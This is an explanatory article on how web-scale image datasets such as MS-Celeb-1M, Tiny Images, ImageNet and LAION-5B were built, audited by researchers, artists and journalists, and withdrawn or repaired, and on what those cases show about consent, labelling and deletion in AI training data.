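# Audits and withdrawals of web-scale image datasets, and their lessons for AI training data

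## How web-scale image datasets are made and withdrawn

A web-scale image dataset is a collection of millions or billions of images, or of links to them, that software has gathered from the web. Developers use them to train AI systems that recognise faces, name the objects in a photograph or generate a picture from a written description. Since 2019, the owners of several well-known datasets have stopped distributing them after outsiders examined their contents. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs, in 2019. Professors at MIT and New York University took down 80 Million Tiny Images (Tiny Images) in 2020, and the nonprofit research organisation LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion captioned images, in December 2023.

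An audit is a systematic examination of this kind, carried out by the dataset's makers or by outsiders. In a withdrawal, the owner stops distributing the dataset, with or without giving a reason. A retraction is a withdrawal with a public reason and a request to stop using existing copies. Tiny Images is a clear example of a retraction. Its makers apologised for derogatory categories and offensive images, promised that the dataset would not return, and asked everyone to delete their copies, in a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020). MS-Celeb-1M simply disappeared from Microsoft's website. When the Financial Times asked why, Microsoft answered "because the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020).

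Researchers use these words loosely. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a case study of six prominent "retractions", but three came with no stated reason, so on the stricter definition they are only withdrawals. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) also distinguishes deprecated datasets, which are still public but should not be used in practice, from retired ones, which are no longer public. The terms are unsettled partly because the practice of withdrawing datasets is unsettled too. Journals have routines for retracting articles, but *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* describes the retraction of research datasets as rare, and Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) had already complained in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the field largely overlooked the subject.

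### Two ways of building a dataset

The older way to build a large image dataset is to type words into search engines and keep the pictures that come back. For *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took their words from WordNet, a dictionary database of English nouns and their relations. They sent all of its non-abstract nouns, about 75,000, to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, and kept up to 3,000 pictures per word. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. Removing blank pictures and duplicates under the same word left 79,302,017. They shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels, partly because their hardware could not hold the full-sized versions and partly because people in their experiments could still recognise more than 80% of scenes at that size. The collection took up 760 gigabytes and fitted on one hard disk.

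The label on each picture was the word used to search for it. When Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand, label accuracy fell as they went down the search results and levelled off at around 44% after the hundredth image. They accepted this noise because their method depended on quantity. WordNet also contains slurs, so the software searched for slurs and filed photographs under them, a consequence that Torralba and colleagues did not discuss. ImageNet, a larger-format dataset built on the same dictionary, added a step in which people checked whether each picture fit its category, but this step did not address whether the category should exist.

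LAION-5B was built in the newer way, without a list of words. Its raw material is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that the archive adds a snapshot roughly every month, and that each recent one covers about three billion pages. Their software searched the archive for image tags with alt text, the description that a web page stores with an image, for instance so that a screen reader can read it aloud to a blind visitor. Each tag provided an image address and a ready-made caption. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images, and the pipeline discarded any file under 5 kilobytes and any caption under five characters.

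What remained was full of captions that had little to do with their pictures, and here the makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, $u$, and the text into another, $v$. Such a list is an embedding, and the model places similar things close together, so that two photographs of beagles have embeddings near each other. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

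$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The pipeline kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) explains that LAION chose these cut-offs by looking at test results. The cut-offs removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) contrasts this filtering by a model with ImageNet's filtering by human annotators.

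A high CLIP score means only that the text matches the image. A scan of a passport with the alt text "my passport" would presumably score well. The makers ran separate detectors over the images but left most of the flagged images in the dataset, with a score attached, so that users could decide for themselves. They tried to filter out illegal images using CLIP embeddings, but an investigator later found that some had got through.

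### From a web page to a model

Suppose a wedding photographer posts a portrait of a guest on the studio's blog, with the alt text "guest in green dress, Leeds". The guest may not know the picture is online. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route such a picture takes and the people who handle it on the way. The paper studies CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that other researchers built from Common Crawl in 2023, much as LAION had built LAION-5B.

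At the start, the photographer or the company that hosts the blog can delete the portrait, while the guest can only ask them to. Deleting it does not remove copies on other sites, which are common. For example, Hong and colleagues traced one document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had collected it from a different image host.

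Next, Common Crawl's software visits the blog and saves the page, including the portrait's address and alt text, in a dated snapshot. The blog's owner can tell crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl obeys, but this affects only future visits. CommonPool drew on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to restrict crawling for AI in 2023. Only Common Crawl could remove the page from an old snapshot, and doing so would not change lists that others had already extracted from it.

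The dataset's makers then write a row in a table with the picture's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, and a hosting platform such as Hugging Face distributes the table. The makers or the platform can delete the row. In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the makers offered an email address and a form for deletion requests, but conceded that the picture would remain on the web for other crawlers to find. They also suggested that people use LAION's search tool to look for their own data and ask the website hosting it to delete it, and said that it would then drop out of LAION-5B automatically. Once the website deletes the picture, nobody can download it from that address, but the row and its caption stay in the dataset. People also have to discover for themselves that their pictures are listed, because LAION did not notify them.

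In the fourth step, a user runs a script that visits every address in the table and saves what it finds. LAION's tool can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine. The portrait is now stored by a company or university that the photographer has never heard of, and no one involved in the earlier steps can delete it. The user can delete this copy, but other users' copies remain.

The last step is training, in which the developer adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit the images and captions. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained this way on subsets of LAION-5B. Deleting the portrait from the disk afterwards does not change the finished model. The model will usually hold no recognisable trace of the portrait, but sometimes a model retains a training example closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation. The developer can retrain the model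 without the portrait or delete the model, but if the model is already public, other people will have copies.

So a deletion at one stage stops further copying from that stage. It does not reach the copies that already exist further on.

### What a list of links leaves out

MIT gave every user of Tiny Images the same 79 million image files, and that source closed when MIT stopped serving them. LAION-5B and CommonPool are link-list datasets, which distribute image addresses, captions and metadata and leave each user to download the images from the websites that host them. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down, a LAION author replied that removal was the hosting website's responsibility. Taking a link list offline does not remove the images from the web, and anyone with an old copy of the list can still download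 them.

However, some dataset links stop working over time. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that about 10% of LAION-5B links no longer worked. Every CommonPool link worked when its makers compiled the dataset in March 2023, but 21.4% failed when Hong and colleagues tried a random 12.8 million of them in April 2025. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reported that 76.1% of 371.8 million CommonPool links had yielded a file by 3 April 2026, so just under 24% had failed.

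Some of these pictures are still online. In the 2025 crawl, about a fifth of the failures, or 4% of all links, were refusals, meaning that the website responded but did not provide the file. Some of those images opened normally in a browser, so the site had probably recognised the download script and blocked it. Refusals made up 6.5% of links in the 2026 crawl. The two crawls used different samples and settings, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend, but it is consistent with the growing number of sites that restrict crawlers.

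Any two users are therefore unlikely to hold exactly the same dataset. The images they get depend on the download date and settings. The 2026 crawl rejected any image under 256 pixels on its shorter side, and after this filter only 39.6% of the links had given a usable image. A website can also put a different image at the old address. This makes audits difficult, because auditors examine what the links return today but often need to know what a developer downloaded in 2022. LAION cannot provide the original images because it says it did not save the raw data.

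Anyone with the right to store the images can avoid the problem by doing so. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own archive because its makers understand the images to be free of copyright. If an image has to be removed, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million.

### Fingerprints for finding copies

Investigators can check whether a dataset contains a particular picture by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like, so it changes little when the picture is resized or slightly edited.

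A copy of a photograph that is half as wide and 10% brighter looks like the same picture, but its cryptographic hash is as different from the original's as an unrelated file's would be. Searching for the original's hash will therefore miss the copy. A perceptual hash can match the two. A very simple one shrinks the picture to a few grey blocks and records 1 for each block brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. If four blocks have brightness 200, 60, 90 and 180, the average is 132.5 and the fingerprint is 1001. In the brighter copy, the blocks measure 220, 66, 99 and 198 and the average is 145.75, so the fingerprint is still 1001. Practical systems use many more blocks, or more sophisticated measurements, and accept fingerprints that differ in a few places.

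Because of that tolerance, two different pictures will sometimes match. The tolerance also has limits, and mirroring the photograph left to right changes this simple hash to 0110. Embeddings match even more loosely, by retrieving pictures of similar things. This helps find suspicious material that nobody has catalogued, but closeness between two embeddings does not show that one image is a copy of the other.

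### The main cases

A withdrawn dataset's contents may remain available in a derivative dataset, which is made by cleaning, relabelling, extending or taking a subset of another dataset. A research group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned subset of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a face recognition contest in 2019, the year Microsoft removed the original. Full copies also circulate. VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* reported copies of both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus.

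DukeMTMC belongs with the others, although it did not come from the web, because Duke took it down in June 2019, the month MS-Celeb-1M disappeared. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) lists three more withdrawn datasets, VGGFace, UCCS and Brainwash. The table includes ImageNet and CommonPool for comparison because their owners kept them available despite criticism from outsiders. The ImageNet figures come from VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and the size of MS-Celeb-1M comes from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

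| Dataset | Made | Size | Who raised the problem | Withdrawn | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | Adam Harvey, an artist; the Financial Times | 2019 | Offline at Microsoft; copies and derivatives still available in 2022 |
| DukeMTMC | 2016 | Video from campus cameras | Adam Harvey; the Financial Times | 2019 | Offline at Duke; full copies elsewhere in 2021 |
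| Tiny Images | 2008 | 79.3 million images | Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, researchers | 2020 | Retracted for good |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion links with captions | David Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory | 2023 | Cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | More than 14 million images | Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, a scholar and an artist | No | Available; in 2019 its makers marked 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people for removal |
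| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion links with captions | Hong and colleagues | No | Researchers were still downloading from it in April 2026 |

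## Face datasets examined by an artist and by journalists

Microsoft made MS-Celeb-1M to help researchers build systems that could recognise a million people. Harvey's *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (2021) explains that Microsoft released photographs of nearly 100,000 people and a list of exactly one million names. Researchers who wanted faces for the other 900,000 names had to gather them from the web. Microsoft had not asked the people in the dataset for consent, and those the Financial Times later contacted did not know they were in it.

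Adam Harvey, an American artist based in Berlin, started MegaPixels in 2017 as an art installation about face recognition. The technologist Jules LaPlace joined the research on the datasets behind the technology. By April 2019 Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and identified some 5,000 academic papers citing them, according to a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Who's using your face*. The project became Exposing.ai in January 2021. Harvey (2021) explains in *About* that the new site let Flickr users check whether dozens of datasets contained their photographs.

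### Reading the names and finding the users

Most of the people in MS-Celeb-1M were American and British actors. To identify the others, Harvey matched names to Wikipedia descriptions, where these existed, and searched the descriptions by keyword. "Journalist" returned 798 people, with 69,219 photographs between them. The count is rough because the search missed anyone without a description, but it showed that "celebrity" covered many people who were merely online for their work. The dataset also included academics, artists and activists, some of them well-known critics of surveillance. Microsoft distributed 107 photographs of the security expert Bruce Schneier and 101 of the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif.

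Press coverage did not clearly distinguish people whose photographs were in the dataset from people who were only on its list of names. *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, said the dataset included the writers Kim Zetter, Adrian Chen and Shoshana Zuboff, and Julie Brill, a former US consumer protection commissioner. Harvey's table of 24 notable people gives photograph counts for only eight. The four people named in the report are among the other sixteen, for whom Microsoft supplied only a name.

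People listed only by name could still end up with their faces in training data. Researchers at a Hong Kong laboratory run jointly with SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, searched for names on the list and collected about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people. Harvey tells people on the list that their faces were "more likely than not" used in this way, which is possible, but this crawl covered at most a third of the 900,000 names.

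Where a dataset had no names, Harvey traced the pictures to their sources. MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset of Flickr photographs, came with the web address of each picture, and the university's documentation shows that the folder names contained the uploaders' account numbers. Harvey could therefore look up the licence on every photograph. The Oxford Town Centre dataset is a video of pedestrians. Harvey's *Oxford Town Centre* (2021) identifies the probable security camera by matching the benches, road and shop signs to a street corner in Oxford, and estimates the year partly from the sweaters in a Gap window.

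Finding out who had used a dataset took more work. *Origins and Endpoints* (Harvey, 2021) describes starting from the paper that introduced a dataset, collecting the papers that cite it, and reading them to decide whether their authors must have downloaded the images. Training or testing a system on the images counted as use, but a passing mention did not. Using a model that somebody else had trained on the images did not count either, because it does not prove that the researchers ever had them. The authors' stated affiliations then gave each use an approximate location on a map.

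More than 100 papers using MS-Celeb-1M passed this check. The users included Microsoft, IBM, Hitachi, SenseTime, Megvii (another Chinese face recognition company) and the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. Microsoft had stated on its website that the dataset was only for non-commercial research, but it also ran a competition with the dataset in 2017, which a Beijing company won.

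### What the Financial Times added

On 10 April 2019 the Financial Times used Harvey's findings in a report on Microsoft's work with the Chinese military university. Researchers from the two institutions had used MS-Celeb-1M in a paper on working out a scene's lighting from a face, a technique with potential uses in 3D face recognition. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told the newspaper that the research raised "red flags" because of the researchers' affiliations and China's use of such technology against minorities.

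A long feature followed on 19 April, opening with Jillian York, a digital rights activist who learned from Harvey that a US government face dataset called IJB-C held nearly a dozen images of her. The newspaper also put the findings to the people who built the datasets. Some researchers replied that, without shared data, only companies such as Facebook and Google, with billions of user photographs, would have the best face recognition. Karl Ricanek, a professor who had built two public face datasets, worried more about those companies than about the government.

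In June the newspaper reported that MS-Celeb-1M had been taken down. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer whose face was in the dataset, objected that "I am in no sense a public person". Microsoft said that the site "was intended for academic purposes", had been run by an employee who had since left, and had been removed. Asked about European data protection law, it also said that the research challenge was over.

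Microsoft's two explanations, that the site no longer had a manager and that its competition had ended, may both be true, and a company has little reason to keep such a site. But neither explains the timing. The site stayed up for more than a year after the 2017 competition, then disappeared within two months of the first Financial Times report. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested that Microsoft acted because its lawyers doubted it had a legal basis for processing biometric data, especially once companies were building products with the dataset. Veale was inferring this from outside the company, and Microsoft said it was not aware of any such implications. Microsoft did not mention the people in the photographs or ask anyone to delete a copy in either explanation.

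### How the other owners explained themselves

| Dataset | What came before the withdrawal | Reason the owner gave | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Financial Times reports | Employee had left; research challenge over | By June 2019 |
| DukeMTMC | Press reports, then an ethics board inquiry | Breach of the approved study terms | 25 April 2019 |
| Brainwash | Harvey's report of Chinese military use | The depositor asked for removal | By 2 June 2019 |
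| Oxford Town Centre | No specific trigger known | None | June 2020 |
| MegaFace | New York Times investigation, October 2019 | Challenge over; upkeep too burdensome | June 2020 |
| Diversity in Faces | NBC News report, March 2019; a lawsuit | None known | By 2022 |

None of these six owners appears to have asked all users to delete their copies. Only Duke said there had been something wrong with how its researchers collected and shared the data.

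In March 2014 the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi's team at Duke used eight cameras to film about 2,000 people on campus, for 85 minutes per camera, at a time when students would be walking between classes. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, said in The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) that the university's Institutional Review Board, which reviews research on human subjects, had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that researchers could obtain on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Press reports prompted the board to investigate, and Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019. Some accounts give June, which is when newspapers reported the withdrawal.

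Tomasi confirmed both breaches in a letter published in The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He apologised to the people he had recorded and said the board was not to blame, because he had failed to consult it "at critical junctures". He also said that posters at every entrance to the area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. The posters are weak evidence of consent, because passers-by may not have read them and were unlikely to have guessed that foreign military academies might one day use the footage. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) reported that the newspaper could not obtain a picture of a poster and that Tomasi had not mentioned consent forms.

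Tomasi also objected that his laboratory had never worked on face recognition. It studied how to follow moving objects on video. The distinction is fair, but the dataset is still connected to surveillance, because many of its users worked on re-identification, matching images of the same pedestrian from different cameras. Harvey's *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (2021) lists papers from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision and two Chinese military institutions, as well as work that the US Department of Homeland Security carried out or supported.

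If researchers had needed to request the data, as the condition about access required, Duke would have had a list of people to contact after the withdrawal. Instead, Schoenfeld said that Duke had "no way of knowing" what downloaders had done with it.

Researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) built a dataset by photographing students with a long lens, without their knowledge, but gave the pictures only to people who accepted a licence agreement. In UCCS's *Addressing concerns from the non research community*, the team offered to delete the pictures of anyone who identified themselves and to contact the researchers who had already downloaded them. The team acknowledged that it had no names, so it would need another picture of a person to search for theirs by face recognition. The team said it took the dataset down because it was spoiled for a competition, rather than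 because of privacy. An outside analysis had shown that information stored with the images could narrow down the likely matches.

Stanford's Brainwash dataset held 11,917 webcam images of customers in a San Francisco café, taken on three days in 2014. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) linked the dataset to two projects at a Chinese military university and attributes its removal to this finding. The timing fits, but the catalogue entry, *Brainwash dataset* (Stewart, 2015), gives only the depositor's request as the reason. Stanford declined to say whether the customers knew they were being filmed, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020).

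The Oxford video's removal is less clearly connected to the investigation. Harvey had already written about the video when Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* listed it as still available in June 2019. Its website disappeared a year later without an announcement. By then, more than 60 research projects had used the footage, which shows about 2,200 pedestrians, and companies were using it to demonstrate social-distancing software.

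MegaFace was much larger, with 4.7 million faces from 3.3 million Flickr photographs. The University of Washington had created it to test whether face recognition still worked among a million strangers, according to the university's *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016). The university's reason for closing the dataset was much like Microsoft's second reason. By then, The New York Times had tracked down several people in the pictures, and most were disturbed to learn how the pictures had been used.

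After researchers showed that commercial systems made more errors on women with darker skin, IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019 to provide a more varied sample of a million faces. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) recounts that IBM took the pictures from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people pictured. After NBC News reported this, IBM said in a statement quoted in Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) that only verified researchers had access.

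IBM also offered to remove photographs on request. But Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) noted that IBM would not reveal whose accounts it had used, so photographers could not easily find out which photographs to ask it to remove. NBC called removal "almost impossible", as quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*. A photographer then sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law. Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics* (2022) marks the dataset as inactive.

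### How far the evidence goes

Harvey's evidence is strong on who was included, because anyone with a copy of MS-Celeb-1M can look up a name and count the photographs. It is also strong on the uses it identifies, because it relies on papers in which users themselves report training on a dataset.

A search of citations cannot find users who don't publish, but the download requests for MegaFace give some idea of who they are. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, obtained these requests from the university through a public records request. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) reports that they came from Europol, the Danish and Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, among thousands of others. Police forces rarely publish computer vision papers, so a search of citations would probably have missed most of them. However, a download request is weaker evidence of use than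 a paper. Harvey's *Origins and Endpoints* describes several of these organisations as having used the dataset, which the requests alone do not prove.

The same gap affects comparisons between countries. Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the verified DukeMTMC citations, or 47.8%, and American researchers for 57. These figures cover only published research on tracking people, so they would understate use in a country whose companies and agencies use such data without publishing.

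It is even harder to establish that the datasets caused harm. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uighurs and other Muslims, and both companies published research using these datasets. The papers do not show that any system deployed in Xinjiang was trained on the photographs. Harvey's page on MS-Celeb-1M notes that Huawei used the dataset and was helping to build a system to track foreign journalists in China, but gives no evidence that the dataset contributed to the system.

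How much this matters depends on the complaint. Greenfield objected to being in the dataset at all, and the name list is enough to confirm that. York told the Financial Times that what shocked her was how others were using her image, and the published papers show only part of that use.

### Why a licence is not consent

IBM and the University of Washington both drew on a collection of 100 million Flickr items with Creative Commons licences. These standard licences let others copy a work on stated conditions, such as crediting the copyright owner or making no commercial use of it. The photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph, so the person photographed usually has no say in the licence.

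Two of the pictures of York in IJB-C came from a photographer friend, who had taken them at closed meetings. A friend can license the copying of a photograph, but that does not mean York agreed to let a government programme use her face to train recognition systems.

HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) attacked NBC for writing that IBM had "scraped" the photographs, when they were licensed. This answers the complaint about copying but not the one about consent. The day after NBC's report, Creative Commons' chief executive made the same distinction in *Use and Fair Use*, writing that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" and that such questions belonged to public policy. Open Future's *AI Commons* criticised Creative Commons for shifting the responsibility to others.

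The statement also noted that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, can permit copying without a licence. If fair use covers training, the developer did not need the photographer's permission, and reserving all rights protects a photographer no more than choosing a Creative Commons licence.

Calling the photographs in MegaFace "licensed" was too simple, even as a matter of copyright. Harvey checked all 3,311,471 of them and found that 69% had licences prohibiting commercial use and all required credit. Harvey reckoned that the dataset gave no credit, so each commercial use would break 3,311,471 licences. That is arguable, because Creative Commons guidance, quoted in Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021), allows a link to a page with the credit in some cases. MegaFace did link to each picture, but only to the bare image file. Proper credit would also create a problem, because it can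 attach a real name to biometric data.

Harvey advises people to stop putting Creative Commons licences on pictures of people. This would have kept a photograph out of Diversity in Faces, whose makers downloaded only images with such a licence. It would not protect people from cameras like those at Duke, or from a pipeline like LAION's, which takes images from ordinary web pages.

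## Audits of labels in Tiny Images and ImageNet

Most complaints about the face datasets were that people had not agreed to be in them. People had not agreed to be in Tiny Images or ImageNet either, but these datasets also labeled people, sometimes with insults. The insults came from WordNet, the dictionary that supplied the labels for both datasets. WordNet's entries for slurs explain what the words mean, but using those entries as image labels applies the slurs to the people pictured.

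### From a dictionary entry to a label

WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, where each is a kind of the one above it. For example, a coffee table is a kind of table, and a table is a kind of furniture. For Tiny Images, Torralba and colleagues collected an average of 1,056 pictures per WordNet noun, and nobody screened the nouns or the pictures for offensive content.

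They also used the tree to recognise what was in a new photograph. Their software found the 80 most similar pictures in the dataset and counted each as a vote for its own noun and every noun above it in the tree. Pictures labelled "artist", "politician" and "taxi driver" therefore all counted towards "person". Pictures labelled with a slur would presumably have counted too, and the slur itself could have received the most votes at the most specific level.

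*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that ImageNet's makers tried to keep slurs out in 2009 by dropping every concept whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory". This missed offensive words whose definitions had no warning. Paid workers then checked the pictures. They saw a concept, its definition and a set of candidate images, and clicked on the images that matched.

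The workers' approval was weaker evidence than it seems. People tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume, and a worker would readily accept those pictures, although most Bahamians in ordinary clothes could not be identified as Bahamian from a photograph.

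### A public demonstration

In September 2019 the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on their two-year study of image datasets. The essay describes ImageNet pictures of a woman in a bikini labeled "slattern", a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob".

"Excavating AI" also objected to labels that were not insulting. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, a difference in rank that doesn't show in a person's face. The paper compared categories such as "debtor" to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's features reveal their character. It concluded that deleting offensive terms would not fix such a dataset, because someone still has to decide what a picture of a person means, which it regarded as a political decision.

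To show the public what effects ImageNet's labels could have, Crawford and Paglen trained a model only on the dataset's categories of people and put it on a website called ImageNet Roulette. When visitors uploaded a photograph, a face detector drew a box around each face and the model printed a category beside it. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation that let the training set "speak for itself". But Crawford and Paglen's choice of training categories also shaped the results, because the model could only assign categories of people.

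ImageNet Roulette is good evidence that a model trained on these labels will apply them to photos of strangers, but much weaker evidence about the systems that companies and researchers were using. Wired (2019) pointed out that those systems typically relied on a smaller version of ImageNet, made for an annual competition, whose 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player.

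The ImageNet team announced it would remove about half of the pictures in the person categories. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues. They ended the demonstration, saying it had made its point.

Paglen also told Wired that the people who build such datasets "seem to have had no idea what's in them". That is a little unfair to ImageNet's makers, who had known since 2009 that WordNet contained slurs but mistakenly relied on the dictionary to flag them. The team replied that the repair was part of an ongoing effort, and the dates support this. Yang and colleagues began their project in autumn 2018 and submitted their paper in August 2019, the month before the essay appeared. The essay therefore cannot have started the repair, although the publicity may have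 affected when the team announced it.

In January 2019, about 1.2 million pictures of people became unavailable on ImageNet's website. The ImageNet team did not explain the change well, and Crawford and Paglen found only a notice that the site was under maintenance.

### How ImageNet's makers repaired it

Yang and colleagues first had twelve graduate students read the definitions of all 2,832 person categories and mark each one as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Sensitive" covered words that could hurt if misapplied, including nationalities, religions and "thief". The researchers told the students to reject a category if they could think of any reason not to include it. The 1,593 rejected categories therefore include "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as slurs, so the total is larger than the number of insults.

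Yang and colleagues next asked whether photographs could show the remaining categories. Online workers rated how easily each word brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. Only 158 categories reached the cut-off of 4, which the researchers chose after looking at the results.

| Result | Categories | Images | Examples | What the makers decided |
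|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 | Orphan, theist, separatist | Remove |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | Policyholder, epidemiologist | Keep, but advise against training on them |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | Gymnast, beekeeper | Keep |

The ratings measure how easily workers could imagine a category, not whether a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored 5, the maximum, presumably because many workers could think of one, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from other women and girls. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and wonder whether even some of the 158 surviving categories belong in the dataset.

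They also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories to see whether it did better on those rated easier to picture. It was right 63.8% of the time on categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, was an exception: it had a low rating, but the model recognised it 89% of the time. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, the workers had accepted them, and artefacts are easy to tell apart from people. So a high test score does not show that a category of people makes sense.

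Yang and colleagues then had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures. They also relied on human judgement to find the people, because a face detector that worked best on one group would have distorted the count. Workers labelled 6.2% of pictures in the average category as showing someone with dark skin, compared with 66.4% in the "rapper" category.

Publishing these labels would have let other researchers measure whether models made more mistakes on some groups than on others. Yang and colleagues decided against it because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress that person. They instead proposed a web tool that would give users a balanced selection of pictures. If the tool balanced a category by leaving out only pictures of men, users could infer that every missing picture showed a man, so the tool would also leave out a tenth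 of the smaller group.

The repair did not change the 1,000-category version, which most researchers used, because all three of its person categories passed both tests.

### Reading the labels of Tiny Images

Other datasets had inherited the same dictionary without any such review. Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, examined several of them in *Large Datasets* (2020). They found that Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's makers had rejected, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

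The labels in Tiny Images were worse. The auditors counted the pictures filed under the offensive nouns in its list. VentureBeat reported nearly 2,000 pictures under the N-word, almost twice the average for a noun in the dataset, and categories called "rape suspect" and "child molester". The Next Web quoted a report by The Register, a technology news site, that pictures of Black people and of monkeys appeared under the same slur. Pictures of women holding their children appeared under "whore".

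This kind of audit requires little more than a copy of the dataset and the patience to read its labels. Its findings are hard to dispute because anyone else with a copy can check the same labels. MIT didn't need to wait for referees, and it acted while the paper was still under review. The peer-reviewed version, *Large Image Datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021), came out the following January.

The audit did not test a model trained on Tiny Images' original nouns, though such a model could well have learned the slurs among them. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a small test collection drawn from Tiny Images, would not have learned the slurs from its labels, because CIFAR-10's makers produced those labels independently. The Next Web therefore went too far when it wrote that any AI model using the dataset was learning racism and sexism.

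### A census of ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane also examined the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. Its labels were mostly harmless, and any problems were more likely to be in the images. With more than 1.3 million images, the dataset was too large for two people to look through, so they used existing models to narrow the search.

Prabhu and Birhane began by counting the people in ImageNet. One set of face-analysis models found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. Another model, run only on the training images, found 132,201 people but made more false detections. In their summary, Prabhu and Birhane write that people make up 8–10% of the dataset, but this figure is the number of people divided by the number of images. Because some images show several people, the share of images with a detected face is lower, closer to 6%. That share would leave out images of people whose faces the models failed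 to detect.

The search for sexual images used a model that scores pictures for nudity and pornography, with the scores averaged within each category. Five categories stood out: bikini, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirt and bra. Five volunteers then inspected the remaining 7,000 or so images. A picture went on the final list only if all five agreed that it belonged in one of four groups: voyeuristic beach photographs, pictures taken up a skirt, exposed genitals or other private parts, and pornography. The published list has 61 pictures, although the paper's summary gives 62. The bikini category accounts for 24.

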